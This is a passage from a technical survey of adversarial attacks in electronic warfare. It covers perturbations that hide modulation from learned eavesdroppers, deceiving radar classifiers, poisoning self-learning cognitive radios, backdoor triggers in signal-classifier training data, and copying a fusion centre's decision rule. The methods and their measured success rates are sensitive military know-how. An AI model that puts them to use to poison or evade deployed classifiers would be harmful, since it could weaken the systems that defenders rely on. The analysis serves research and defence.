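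The perturbations that defeated the learned decoders were far weaker than the random noise in their training signals, so "elsewhere" can't simply mean far from the training data. They were unusual because of their direction, which the attacker chose separately for each block. Adversarial training adds examples in such directions and makes classifiers more robust, which supports this explanation. But it also changes which features the network relies on, so we can't use its success to decide which of the two explanations is correct.

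A formula doesn't guarantee safety either. It gives an answer for every input, but the answer is reliable only if the signal and channel match the formula's assumptions.

### Deceiving a radar and its classifier together

Some radar researchers design deceptive signals specifically to mislead a neural network. Ma and colleagues consider a radar that alters its own transmissions so that an enemy's network can't recognise their type. The network classifies an image of how the signal's frequencies change over time. This image leaves out the phase, so the radar can't convert an altered image back into a signal to transmit. Ma and colleagues instead work backwards through the image to the signal's complex spectrum, which includes the phase, and alter that.

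One study simulated three kinds of radar signal and computed perturbations on five neural networks. With full knowledge of the network, this method caused errors on 80 to 100 per cent of signals. On four other networks, the same perturbations caused errors on 20 to 67 per cent, and in many cases on almost exactly two-thirds. A classifier that gave every signal the same label would also be wrong two-thirds of the time if the three classes were equally common. The transferred perturbations may therefore have overwhelmed the classifiers without giving the attacker much control over their answers. All of the targets were neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a classical recogniser would have made the same mistakes.

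Some radars now use a neural network to recognise jamming. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) proposes adding a small adversarial perturbation to a jammer's false echoes, a conventional form of deception, so that the network misidentifies them. The radar could then misidentify its target or lose track of it.

The perturbation must pass through pulse compression, the radar's matched filtering, before it reaches the network. The filter favours signals that resemble the transmitted pulse, so a perturbation that works on stored samples may emerge too weak or distorted to fool the network. The attacker therefore has to account for both the classical and learned stages of the receiver. If the attack works, the false echo can capture the range gate by the old method while the perturbation keeps the network from recognising the jamming.

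## Is hiding a signal from a learned eavesdropper a new kind of masking?

In a self-protection attack, a transmitter perturbs its own signal to mislead an eavesdropper. This is also the aim of masking in military doctrine, and both risk causing errors at the friendly receiver with the energy meant to confuse the eavesdropper.

Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, describe interception as four steps. An eavesdropper tunes to the right frequency, detects a transmission, works out the signal's features and demodulates it into bits. Covert communication tries to prevent detection, while encryption protects the bits even if all four steps succeed. A self-protection attack targets the third step. If the eavesdropper misidentifies the modulation, it has a harder time decoding the signal and can't tailor jamming to it.

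Jamming is a good reason to hide the modulation even when the message is encrypted. Vo-Huu and Noubir (2014), in *CBM*, point out that a 64-QAM link needs a signal about 18 dB above the noise to keep bit errors down to one in a million. A jammer with about a sixtieth of the transmitter's power can therefore make the link unreliable, while disrupting BPSK would take a much stronger jammer. But Wi-Fi packets carry their data rate in an unprotected header, so an enemy who can read it doesn't need to classify the signal.

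### Low power, narrow beams and spread spectrum

The simplest way to hide a signal is to transmit less power. A directional antenna can also concentrate power on the friendly receiver, so an eavesdropper outside the beam gets a weaker signal. How well either method works depends on where the eavesdropper is.

Spread spectrum gives the friendly receiver an advantage that doesn't depend on position. In one version, the transmitter multiplies each bit by a fast pattern of +1s and −1s, which spreads the signal over a wider band. With 100 values per bit, a receiver that has the pattern gets 20 dB of processing gain, which an eavesdropper without the pattern doesn't get. That gain is enough to recover a signal that arrives 10 dB below the noise.

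The signal still raises the total power in the band by 10 per cent. An eavesdropper who knows the normal noise level accurately could detect that rise by averaging for long enough, but would have to find the pattern to read the message.

### Hiding the modulation with a shared key

Engineers were also concealing modulation before anyone attacked neural networks in radios. In Vo-Huu and Noubir's scheme, every transmission uses the most complex modulation that the system supports, whatever the link would normally use. Suppose that this is 16-QAM, and that the link is only good enough for QPSK:

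1. The transmitter takes the message two bits at a time and passes them through an error-correcting code that produces four bits. The output also depends on earlier message bits.
2. Each group of four bits selects one of the 16 points in the constellation. Vo-Huu and Noubir searched for codes that keep different symbol sequences far apart on the I/Q plane. They rejected codes that used some points more often than others, since an eavesdropper could notice the imbalance.
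3. The transmitter shuffles the symbols in each block. If the block has m symbols, where m is a prime number, position x gets the symbol numbered Ax + B, less any multiples of m. A secret key, the packet number and the block number determine A and B. With m = 7, A = 3 and B = 2, symbols 0 to 6 go out in the order 2, 5, 1, 4, 0, 3, 6.
4. An encrypted header identifies the code and the packet number.
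5. The friendly receiver decrypts the header, puts the symbols back in order and decodes them.

The shuffling prevents an eavesdropper from finding the code by trying every known one and keeping the best fit. A classifier can therefore correctly identify the modulation as 16-QAM and still reveal nothing about the data rate.

In simulations with 64-QAM as the common modulation, the strongest codes needed about 5 to 6.5 dB less power than the original modulations for the same error rate. That comparison favors the codes, because the original modulations had no error correction and most real radios use it. The shuffling may also be weaker than Vo-Huu and Noubir suggest. The formula allows only m(m − 1) orders, or about a million for a block of 1,009 symbols, and an enemy with a recording might be able to try them all.

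### What a perturbation costs the sender

An adversarial perturbation needs no shared key and no change to the friendly receiver. To measure how much it degrades friendly reception, Flowers and colleagues used the fast gradient method with full knowledge of the eavesdropper's network. Unlike in their direct-access test, the perturbation had to survive channel noise. The friendly receiver was perfectly synchronised but had no information about the perturbation.

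| Modulation | Perturbation relative to signal | Eavesdropper | Friendly receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −4 dB | Accuracy near 0% | No noticeable extra errors above a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB; otherwise needs about 4 dB more power |
| BPSK | −8 dB | Nearly always wrong in weak noise, but right 20% of the time at 10 dB | Needs about 2 dB more power |
| 16-QAM | −4 dB | Less confused than by an ordinary signal with the same bit error rate | 16% of bits wrong even without noise |

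For QPSK, cutting the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20 per cent came with a penalty of about 4 dB. For 8-PSK, perturbations of −8 dB or stronger caused bit errors even without noise, so the link would need error correction.

The 16-QAM perturbation harmed the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper. If both received the signal equally well, the sender would have done better to send it unperturbed at lower power. Weaker perturbations worked on 16-QAM, but only when the eavesdropper had a clear signal.

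Transmitting more power also makes the sender easier to detect. An extra 4 dB is 2.5 times the power, and in open space it extends the distance at which an enemy can pick up the signal by nearly 60 per cent. This helps an enemy who only wants to find the transmitter, whatever modulation the classifier outputs.

Noise made the perturbation less effective for three of the four modulations. An eavesdropper with a poor signal may therefore be harder to fool than one with a clear signal, whereas transmitting at low power works better against the one with the poor signal. Flowers and colleagues suggest that perturbations are most useful against a nearby eavesdropper, and that lower power or beam steering may be better against a distant one.

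Small errors in the eavesdropper's processing also weakened the attack. The network had learned to tolerate frequency errors of up to 1 per cent of the sample rate, but an error of 0.1 per cent raised its accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10 per cent. With a perturbation 12 dB below the signal, starting the block four samples (half a symbol) late could raise accuracy by 20 per cent. An eavesdropper could exploit this by classifying the same recording several times with different offsets and comparing the results.

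### Designing around the friendly receiver's errors

Flowers and colleagues limited the perturbation's power and then measured the damage to the message. Hameed and colleagues instead included the friendly receiver's errors in the design. One of their methods maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty for bit errors. Another moves the signal only in directions that leave the bit error rate roughly unchanged. If g is the gradient of the classifier's loss, and d is a direction of length 1 in which bit errors rise fastest, the signal moves along

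g − (g·d)d.

For example, if g is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the signal moves along (0, 4). The sender confuses the eavesdropper somewhat less in order to protect the message.

Finding d is hard because a tiny change to a signal usually changes no decoded bits, so the bit error rate has no useful gradient. Hameed and colleagues estimated a gradient by nudging the signal in 400 random directions and counting the errors. To save computing time, they did this for 100 blocks at once, which would delay a real transmission.

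Their simulations used eight modulations, an error-correcting code and a perturbation with about 7 per cent of the signal's energy. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the basic attack, which ignored bit errors, cut the eavesdropper's accuracy from 99.6 to 7 per cent on QPSK and from 98.6 to 1.7 per cent on 8-PSK. BPSK was much harder to hide, and the eavesdropper's accuracy on it was still 76 per cent. Random noise of the same strength made little difference to accuracy.

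When the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 12 dB, the error-aware methods fooled the eavesdropper about as well as the basic attack and caused fewer bit errors. The improvement was significant for 64-QAM, but errors were still well above those of an unperturbed signal. A more redundant code, which sent one message bit for every two transmitted instead of two for every three, eliminated 64-QAM's bit errors at 16 dB and above but cut the data rate by a quarter.

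DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, trained a neural network to produce the perturbed signal in a single pass, so the transmitter wouldn't have to calculate new gradients for every block. Training minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Evasion:** −log(1 − p), where p is the eavesdropper's confidence in the true modulation.
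- **Communication:** the bit error rate after decoding, multiplied by the distance between the original and perturbed symbols.
- **Power:** the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's energy.

The second loss includes the distance because, unlike the bit error rate, it has a gradient.

With QPSK and a Hamming code, the system needed 1.5 to 2 dB less power to reach a bit error rate of one in a thousand than a system designed and run without the code. Much of that reduction could come from the code itself. A fairer test used the code in both cases but trained only one of the networks with it. Training with the code improved communication by roughly 25 per cent. That network had apparently learned to put its changes where the code could correct them, without being given a description of how the code worked.

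### Filters and better-trained eavesdroppers

An earlier version of the same system put much of the perturbation outside the signal's frequency band. The friendly receiver filtered out this extra energy, but the attack worked only if the eavesdropper didn't filter the signal too. DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020, *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*) replaced the power-based loss term with one that compares the spectra of the perturbation and the signal. The version that best kept the perturbation in band also caused many more bit errors. Giving communication more weight reduced the errors but made the eavesdropper more accurate.

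In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier for 26 modulations with perturbations 20 dB below the signal. Filtering cut the success rate of four standard attacks from 92–98 per cent to 41–45 per cent, but a perturbation designed to stay in band still fooled the classifier on 90 per cent of filtered signals. Wen and colleagues didn't measure bit errors at a friendly receiver, so we don't know how many the in-band perturbation would add.

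Better training also helps an eavesdropper. Hameed and colleagues trained a classifier on signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the clearest and gradually adding noisier ones. It then recognised more than 60 per cent of signals even under an idealised attack in which the sender knew the exact noise at the eavesdropper. A stronger perturbation reduced its accuracy again but caused more bit errors, which the sender could reduce by lowering the data rate.

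An eavesdropper can also change how its classifier represents the signal. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) studied classifiers that identify individual transmitters by small imperfections in their hardware. The sender computed perturbations on the friendly receiver's classifier and relied on them to fool the eavesdropper's. An eavesdropper that used a time-frequency representation performed about as well as the friendly receiver, provided the sender didn't know about this defence. As in modulation classification, the sender must design a signal against a model that the eavesdropper can replace.

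An eavesdropper may also detect a perturbation through the preamble, a known sequence at the start of many packets. Receivers use the preamble, as they use pilots, to estimate the channel. If the perturbation covers the preamble, an eavesdropper might estimate the perturbation as if it were channel distortion. *Waveform Manipulation Against DNN-based Modulation Classification Attacks* (2023) therefore proposes adding the perturbation only to the part of the packet that carries the message.

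### A disguise that doesn't depend on the model

*Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a way to make one modulation look like another without designing for a particular eavesdropper. To disguise QPSK as 16-QAM, the transmitter replaces each QPSK symbol with a random choice from the four 16-QAM points in the same quadrant of the I/Q plane. If all four are equally likely, the result has the same constellation and symbol frequencies as real 16-QAM.

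The accuracy of the four neural classifiers tested fell to zero as the signal became clearer, because a clearer signal looked more like 16-QAM. The signal is genuinely ambiguous, so a likelihood-based classifier with the same candidate modulations should also report 16-QAM.

Wang and Wang describe a special friendly receiver that identifies the 16-QAM point and then looks up the original symbol. But in the version they simulated, an ordinary QPSK receiver could also recover the symbol, because it only needs to detect which quadrant the point is in. An eavesdropper who ignored the classifier and tried QPSK would therefore recover the bits too. The sender could prevent this by secretly changing which points belong to which symbol, but the grouping would then work as a shared key.

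The disguise needs more power than an adversarial perturbation because some of the new points lie close to the boundaries between quarters. By calculation, QPSK disguised this way needs about 6.4 dB more power to keep the bit error rate that ordinary QPSK has at 10 dB, just under one in a thousand. Flowers and colleagues' perturbation needed about 4 dB more. Exploiting their network's weakness therefore saved the sender roughly 2.4 dB, although this compares a calculation with one experiment. The sender gets this saving only if the eavesdropper uses a vulnerable model.

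A second version uses several antennas and needs no change to the friendly receiver. To send 16-QAM, one antenna transmits a point such as 1 + j, where j marks the Q axis, and two others transmit shifts such as 2 and 2j. Each antenna uses only four points, but the three signals add up to 3 + 3j at the friendly receiver. In simulations, an eavesdropper who separated the three signals couldn't identify the modulation, even with classifiers based on cumulants and other hand-chosen statistics. The signals add up correctly only if the transmitter knows the channel to the friendly receiver.

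The evidence is against Wang and Wang's claim that adversarial perturbations have little effect on classifiers with hand-chosen features. Hameed and colleagues' methods also misled a decision tree that used such features, with about the same bit error rate as their attack on a neural network. The cumulant classifier that Maroto and colleagues attacked was fragile too.

### How long the protection lasts

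Masking has always involved a trade-off between confusing the eavesdropper and serving the intended receiver. An adversarial perturbation differs from older methods mainly in what it keeps the eavesdropper from learning.

| Method | What the eavesdropper lacks | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low power or a narrow beam | A strong enough signal | Shorter range, or having to aim | Moving closer or into the beam |
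| Spread spectrum with a secret pattern | Processing gain | A wider band | Learning the pattern |
| Encryption | The key to the message | Computation and sharing keys | Obtaining the key or breaking the cipher |
| Vo-Huu and Noubir's scheme | The code and symbol order | A more complex receiver and sharing keys | Obtaining the key, or perhaps trying every order |
| Adversarial perturbation | A classifier that resists it | About 2 to 4 dB for BPSK and QPSK | Changing the classifier, or bypassing it |

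The friendly receiver in these experiments is ordinary and has no secret information, so an enemy with the same receiver and an equally good signal can recover the same bits. The enemy doesn't know the modulation, but there may be only about a dozen to try, and the right one will usually produce recognisable structure, such as valid codewords. Someone with a recording can try them later, or run a new classifier on it years afterwards.

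An enemy who knows the modulation, owns an identical radio and records every symbol still can't read an encrypted message without the key. But encryption doesn't conceal the modulation, so the enemy can still choose jamming to suit it. A perturbation might help against jamming even if it delays the enemy only briefly, because a jammer has to act before the packet ends.

The effect of a perturbation is harder to predict than the effect of low power or spread spectrum, because the sender usually can't inspect the eavesdropper's model. The sender can measure the friendly receiver's bit errors, but a passive eavesdropper transmits nothing that would reveal when a new classifier has made the perturbation useless.

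## Can an enemy corrupt what a receiver learns?

Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, so it can cause errors long after the attacker has stopped transmitting. An adversarial perturbation leaves the target's model unchanged, and the errors end when the transmission does. Radio researchers were writing about poisoning before 2013, when work on images made adversarial examples famous.

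### Radios that an enemy can teach

A cognitive radio senses its surroundings and adjusts its own frequency, power or modulation in response. Clancy and Goergen (2008), in *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, warned that if a radio can learn from its environment, hostile parts of that environment can influence what it learns. They distinguished policy radios, which follow fixed rules, from learning radios, which try different settings and remember the results.

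Suppose an attacker jams the channel whenever a radio switches to a faster modulation. A policy radio stays slow for as long as the attack lasts, but a learning radio may learn to associate faster modulations with lower data rates and keep avoiding them after the jamming stops.

The same difference appears in primary-user emulation, which other researchers had described by 2006. In some bands, secondary users may transmit whenever the licensed transmitter, the primary user, is silent. An attacker who imitates the primary user's signal drives them off the channel and can use it alone. This is ordinary spoofing, and it works on any detector that can't tell the imitation from the original, whether or not the detector learned its rule. The other radios return once the attacker stops. But some radios keep statistics on when the primary user transmits, to predict its next silence. If an attacker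 makes a regular pattern look random while these radios are learning it, they will keep missing chances to transmit after the attack ends.

An attacker can also choose the lesson. Suppose a radio scores each combination of settings by

f = w₁P + w₂R + w₃S,

where P, R and S are ratings for low power, data rate and security, and the weights reflect their importance. Two encryption settings have security ratings s₁ and s₂, with s₂ the stronger, and both normally give a data rate of r₂. The attacker jams the channel only when the radio tries the stronger setting, which cuts the rate to r₁. The weaker setting then gets the higher score if

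r₁ < r₂ − (w₃/w₂)(s₂ − s₁).

With weights of 1 for rate and 2 for security, a normal rate of 10, and security ratings of 1 for the weaker encryption and 2 for the stronger, the radio drops the stronger encryption when its rate falls below 8. Jamming therefore only has to cut the data rate by slightly more than a fifth.

People can learn the same false lesson. Clancy and Goergen point out that an engineer whose link fails every time encryption is on may eventually blame the encryption and leave it off. A radio is vulnerable to the attack only if it learns while operating, so one that observes its environment once and then searches offline for the best settings is immune.

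In another of their scenarios, the attacker turns a secondary user into a jammer. Whenever the primary user is silent, the attacker blocks the secondary user's transmissions with a signal that its radio's sensors don't detect. The radio learns that it can communicate only while the primary user is active, so it transmits then.

Clancy and Goergen recommend that radios let learned relationships expire, compare conclusions with one another, and reject conclusions that contradict known principles. The last recommendation is hard to put into practice. A radio might find that a wider band gives it less capacity, which contradicts information theory, but an innocent transmitter on the next channel could be the cause. Comparing conclusions may also let an attacker who influences a few radios influence the whole group.

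### Moving the boundary in a self-organising map

A year later, Clancy and Khawar (2009) demonstrated such an attack in *Security threats to signal classifiers using self-organizing maps*. Their simulated attackers temporarily manipulated their own signals, which made other radios permanently misclassify the attackers as primary users. The classifier was a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups unlabelled signals.

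Khawar (2010), in *Spectrum Sensing Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, a master's thesis, explains the method in detail. The receiver first reduces each signal to a few statistics, called features. The map is a grid of nodes, each with its own set of feature values. When a signal arrives, the map finds the node with the closest values and moves that node, and to a lesser extent its neighbours, towards the signal:

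w ← w + ηa(F − w).

Here w is a node's values, F is the signal's features and η is the learning rate. The factor a is 1 for the closest node, 0.5 for its neighbours and 0 for all the others. After many signals, the nodes gather around the common types of signal and leave sparse regions between them. A clustering rule draws the boundary between primary and secondary users through one of these sparse regions.

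Because every signal changes the map, an attacker can move the boundary by transmitting. Suppose there is only one feature, and three neighbouring nodes near the boundary have values of 4, 5.2 and 6. The first node is on the primary user's side and the third is on the secondary users' side. The middle node is closer to the third, so it counts as secondary. With a learning rate of 0.4, an attacker sends two signals whose feature value is 4.7:

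| | Primary-side node | Middle node | Secondary-side node | Middle node counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 4.00 | 5.20 | 6.00 | Secondary |
| After one signal | 4.14 | 5.00 | 5.74 | Secondary |
| After two signals | 4.25 | 4.88 | 5.53 | Primary |

The middle node is now slightly closer to the first node, so signals that resemble the middle node pass for the primary user's. The map's updates shrink as it receives more signals, which lets it settle. This probably also helps the attack last, because genuine signals that arrive later move the nodes less than the attacker's signals did.

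In one of Khawar's simulations, the primary user transmitted FM, the secondary users BPSK and the attacker 16-QAM. At first, the map's strongest boundary separated FM from the two digital signals. The attacker then sent decoys with features between those of FM and 16-QAM, and the map merged FM and 16-QAM into one class and put BPSK in another.

Further tests with artificial features had mixed results. In one arrangement, the map misclassified the attacker as a primary user 42 per cent of the time without any attack. Decoys with in-between features raised this to 75 per cent, and a dense cluster of decoys in one place raised it to 98 per cent. When the attacker's normal features were closer to the secondary users', the in-between decoys had no effect and the cluster achieved only 11 per cent. The more successful attacks were therefore against a classifier that already made this mistake often.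 Reaching 98 per cent also required the attacker to transmit as many decoys as there were genuine signals, though a third as many still achieved 91 per cent.

Clancy and Khawar's 2009 attack changed what a network learned, so it is not an early version of the 2013 work on images, which fooled networks that had finished training. At about the same time as the 2009 attack, researchers outside radio were studying how to poison the training of spam filters. Still, some radio engineers understood the danger of learning from an enemy's signals a decade before most of the experiments on learned radios.

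### Poisoning a radio that retrains itself

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) simulated a transmitter that shares a channel with other traffic. Each time slot begins with a short sensing period. A neural network uses the ten latest power measurements to predict whether the channel is idle, and the transmitter sends data if the network predicts that it is.

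The attacker listened for the acknowledgement that the receiver sent after each successful transmission, without needing to decode it. The attacker trained a network on 500 slots of these observations to predict successful transmissions. The network missed only 4 of 95 successes and gave 8 false alarms in the other 405 slots. The attacker could then transmit when interference would do the most harm.

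| Attack | Successful transmissions as a share of idle slots | Share of transmissions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97% |
| Jamming the data with the same energy budget | 42% | 41% |
| False signals during sensing | 3% | 75% |
| False signals during retraining only | 87% | 61% |

Only the last attack is poisoning in the usual sense, because it changes the model and the attacker has stopped transmitting by the time the damage occurs. *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (Shi, Erpek and colleagues, 2019) also uses "poisoning" for false signals sent during sensing, which mislead a network without changing it.

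The drop to 87 per cent understates how much worse the retrained network had become at recognising a busy channel. It judged 69 of 390 busy slots to be idle, compared with 2 of 404 before the attack. The transmitter therefore often sent data on top of other traffic, much like the unwitting jammer that Clancy and Goergen had imagined. The network probably made these errors because the retraining examples kept their correct "idle" labels but now contained the attacker's strong signal, which taught it that a strong signal needn't mean a busy channel.

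These false signals were as powerful as the genuine background traffic, and a simple energy detector would also have mistaken them for that traffic. But a detector with a fixed threshold would have recovered as soon as the false signals stopped. The lasting effect depends on retraining, and the attacker has to know when that happens. Sagduyu and colleagues assume the radio retrains at regular intervals, which the attacker can identify from sudden changes in the accuracy of its own predictions.

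### Triggers planted in training

In a Trojan or backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training examples and gives them a false label. The trained model works normally except on signals that contain the trigger.

In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) trained a network to distinguish 8-PSK signals from 16-QAM and used a phase rotation as the Trojan's trigger. They rotated some of the 16-QAM training examples and relabelled them as 8-PSK. With 100 altered examples, 10 per cent of the total, the network classified over 90 per cent of rotated 16-QAM signals as 8-PSK at every noise level. Even with 400 altered examples, it classified ordinary signals almost as accurately as one trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy test wouldn't have exposed the Trojan.

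Training the network on randomly rotated signals as a defence cut its accuracy on clean signals from 80 to 52 per cent. A better method trained a second classifier to tell clean signals from altered ones using the network's internal responses, and it was over 98 per cent accurate. To train that classifier, a defender would apparently need known examples of both kinds of signal.

In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) created the trigger in the transmitter, before the dataset existed. A power amplifier clips any part of a signal that exceeds a certain amplitude. The attacker slightly raises the parts just below that limit so that the amplifier clips them too, and the result looks like natural distortion. With 5 per cent of the signals altered, the attack succeeded about 95 per cent of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio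 of 8 dB. Three detection methods, including one that groups the classifier's internal responses, failed to find it.

An attacker can also place a trigger where it will most influence the classifier. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, estimated which part of a signal mattered most to a classifier and altered only that part. With about 4 per cent poisoning, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time in heavy noise and 80 per cent in weak noise, and it worked on three types of neural network. This trigger also evaded the three detection methods. But two of those methods have identical scores in both papers, even though the triggers differ, so the second result adds little to the first.

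In all these experiments, the attacker changes the labels as well as the signals. An enemy with only a transmitter couldn't change the labels. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu suggest that an attacker could tamper with a widely shared dataset, a pre-trained model or the hardware during manufacture. Tampering with any of these has more in common with sabotage than with EW.

### Copying a decision rule from its effects

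An attacker can sometimes build a substitute model by watching how the target reacts. Sagduyu and colleagues' attacker did this by watching acknowledgements. *When Attackers Meet AI* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a group of radios that measure the energy in a television channel and report it to a fusion centre. The centre combines the reports and announces whether the channel is free.

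The attacker controls a few of the radios but can't see the others' reports or the centre's decision rule. It trains a substitute for that rule on its own reports and the centre's announcements. Once the substitute is accurate enough, the attacker looks for the smallest change to its reports that would reverse the centre's decision. In experiments with real signal measurements, up to 82 per cent of these attacks succeeded. A defence that limited the influence of any small group of radios reduced the disruption by up to 80 per cent.

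A fusion centre may use statistical tests or trust scores instead of a trained model. The attacker treats the centre as a black box, so they can copy its decision rule whether or not the centre learned it.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes more direct ways to copy models that answer queries. Some attackers solve equations for the model's exact parameters. A radio attacker can rarely use these methods. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), the attacker instead collects signals from devices similar to the victim's and trains a substitute model on them. This requires no response from the target, but the substitute's quality is limited by how similar the devices are.

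### False emissions and provoked radars

Armed forces have long tried to corrupt what their enemies learn from radio signals. According to DRDO, India's defence research organisation, both sides in the First World War sent false transmissions and dummy traffic. *ELINT*, a textbook on intercepting radar signals, describes noise jamming as an unlikely way to hide a radar from enemy collectors, because it would generally interfere with the radar too. Spoofing the collectors is a more realistic threat, particularly in peacetime.

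Analysts compile threat libraries partly from recorded signals. The libraries list the frequencies, pulse widths and other characteristics of known emitters. A radar warning receiver identifies a threat by comparing incoming signals with its library. If an enemy operates a radar with misleading settings for years, the library will list those settings. Wartime reserve modes have a similar effect, since the library can't include a mode that nobody has transmitted.

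Model copying also has a close precedent in what doctrine calls probing. In the early 1960s, the CIA's PALLADIUM project sent false echoes to Soviet radars while the Americans monitored Soviet communications to learn whether the operators had seen them. By varying the apparent size of the target, they could estimate the smallest aircraft that a radar would detect. Like Luo and colleagues' attacker, they controlled the input, observed the reaction and inferred the rule. The main difference is that the Americans estimated a few quantities that an engineer could interpret, whereas a substitute network reproduces a decision without explaining it.

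### Weights instead of entries

If an analyst discovers that an enemy faked a signal in a threat library, the analyst can delete that entry and the rest of the library still works. A neural network trained on the same recording is harder to correct, because the fake has slightly changed many of the network's weights and none of them represents that signal alone. The simplest remedy is to retrain the network without the recording, but this is possible only if someone has kept the training data and knows where each recording came from.

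An analyst could still inspect each recording, but recordings are much harder to check than library entries because noise and channel effects can hide a small alteration. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu think finding minor phase shifts by hand is often infeasible.

A Trojan's ability to stay hidden isn't entirely new. A false library entry also does nothing until a matching signal arrives, and the receiver handles all other signals correctly. But an analyst can read through the library and question any odd-looking entry, which isn't possible with a network's weights.

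Labels give a defender some protection because an analyst decides what to call each signal. An enemy who transmits a false signal has to make the whole situation convincing to the analyst, for example by transmitting from a ship that might plausibly carry such a radar. A system that learns from its own experience has no analyst to check this. The attacks that succeeded by transmission alone were on such systems, the self-organising map and the spectrum sensor that retrained itself.

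### EW systems that adapt

"Cognitive EW" usually refers to equipment that can work out a response to an unfamiliar signal during a mission. DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme, which began in 2012, aimed to give aircraft this ability against radars missing from their libraries. However, a military doesn't necessarily field what its research programmes aim to build. Armed forces seldom disclose how their equipment chooses a response, and it is hard to find firm public evidence that any system fielded in 2025 or 2026 retrains itself during missions. The label "cognitive" isn't enough evidence, because a system that chooses quickly among stored responses can also appear to learn.

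The distinction matters because it determines what an enemy's false signals can do:

| How the system adapts | Effect of false signals | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| It selects from stored responses | It chooses the wrong response | Until the signals stop |
| Engineers retrain it between missions | The next version may contain errors | Until they retrain it on clean data |
| It learns during the mission | Its behaviour changes while it is in use | Until it relearns or someone resets it |

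EW reprogramming already exposes forces to something like the middle case, because engineers update systems using signals that the enemy chose to transmit.

A jammer that learns during a mission is also vulnerable because it needs evidence of the victim's reaction to find out which signals work, and the victim can falsify that evidence. In a defence by Sagduyu and colleagues, the transmitter deliberately made some wrong decisions, in the slots where its network was most confident, so that the attacker's model learned from misleading results. Successful transmissions under the sensing attack rose from 3 to 76 per cent of idle slots. The receiver could mislead the attacker in much the same way by acknowledging packets that never arrived.

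If a radio can't keep relearning, Clancy and Goergen recommend that it learn only in a controlled environment where outside auditors confirm that no hostile signals are present. That would be difficult for cognitive EW, because enemy signals are the ones it most needs to learn.

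## Would an enemy who can jam choose an adversarial perturbation instead?

An enemy who already owns a jammer might still compute a perturbation if it could do something jamming can't, or do the same thing with less power, less risk of discovery or less harm to the enemy's own radios. Few researchers have tested adversarial and traditional methods against the same model. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues did so in their RAND study and found that the traditional methods worked better.

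### Disguised voices and hidden vehicles

The RAND researchers imagined a force that searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic, and uses AI models to sort through the results. For the radio traffic, they used Mandarin recordings of 100 people and a model that identifies speakers. They then altered the recordings, as an enemy might before transmitting them.

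| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Gradient-based perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10 per cent seriously damaged the model's performance, and a listener wouldn't notice the difference. But a defender could train the model on recordings with many sampling rates.

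The comparison is unfair to the gradient-based attack, which was designed to make speech-to-text software transcribe a false phrase and affected speaker identification only as a side effect. The attack was a version of the Carlini-Wagner algorithm, and with full knowledge of the speech-to-text software it succeeded every time, for example turning "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward". Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues also mention FAKEBOB, which other researchers designed for speaker recognition. It succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time over the air, though typical tests of this kind put a loudspeaker next to a microphone in a quiet room. An attack like FAKEBOB might have done better than both static and a lower sampling rate.

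The RAND researchers also sent recordings over a real radio link. The received audio had too much static for the software to transcribe properly, whether or not the researchers had perturbed it. Since noise on an ordinary link was enough to make the software fail on unaltered recordings, this test shows more about the software than about the attack.

The radar test used images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed picture. It simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes about 30 cm wide that reflect radar strongly and appear as bright spots. The model's score, which measures how well it locates and identifies vehicles, fell from 57 to 32 per cent when every vehicle had a reflector on it. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the model scored 56 per cent.

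Reflectors are an old countermeasure, and here they worked by an old method, covering a vehicle's echo with a brighter one. But the retrained model recovered almost all its accuracy, so the images must still have contained enough information to recognise the vehicles. The same was true of the BPSK receiver that faced a jammer of strength 1.2.

An enemy with an emitter could use digital radio frequency memory (DRFM) to add noise or false objects anywhere in the radar image, fooling people as well as models. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue that such an enemy has no operational reason to send a signal that fools only models. Their argument is convincing if both signals need the same power, but less so if fooling only the model takes much less.

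The argument also depends on whether a person looks at the image. In the RAND scenario, analysts can examine only a small part of the data, and they check what the models detect. An analyst may never see a vehicle that the models miss, so fooling the models could be enough to hide it. A decoy has to pass the analyst's check, so the ability to fool people is much more valuable for decoys than for hiding vehicles.

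### From stored samples to real transmissions

The RAND camera experiment shows why success in digital tests is weak evidence that an attack will work in the field. Adding patterns to images digitally reduced the detection of vehicles to nearly zero. But when the researchers attached printed patterns to a real Jeep, the effect disappeared once the drone filming it rose above about 30 metres. A radio perturbation also has to remain effective after travelling over the air to the receiver that feeds the model.

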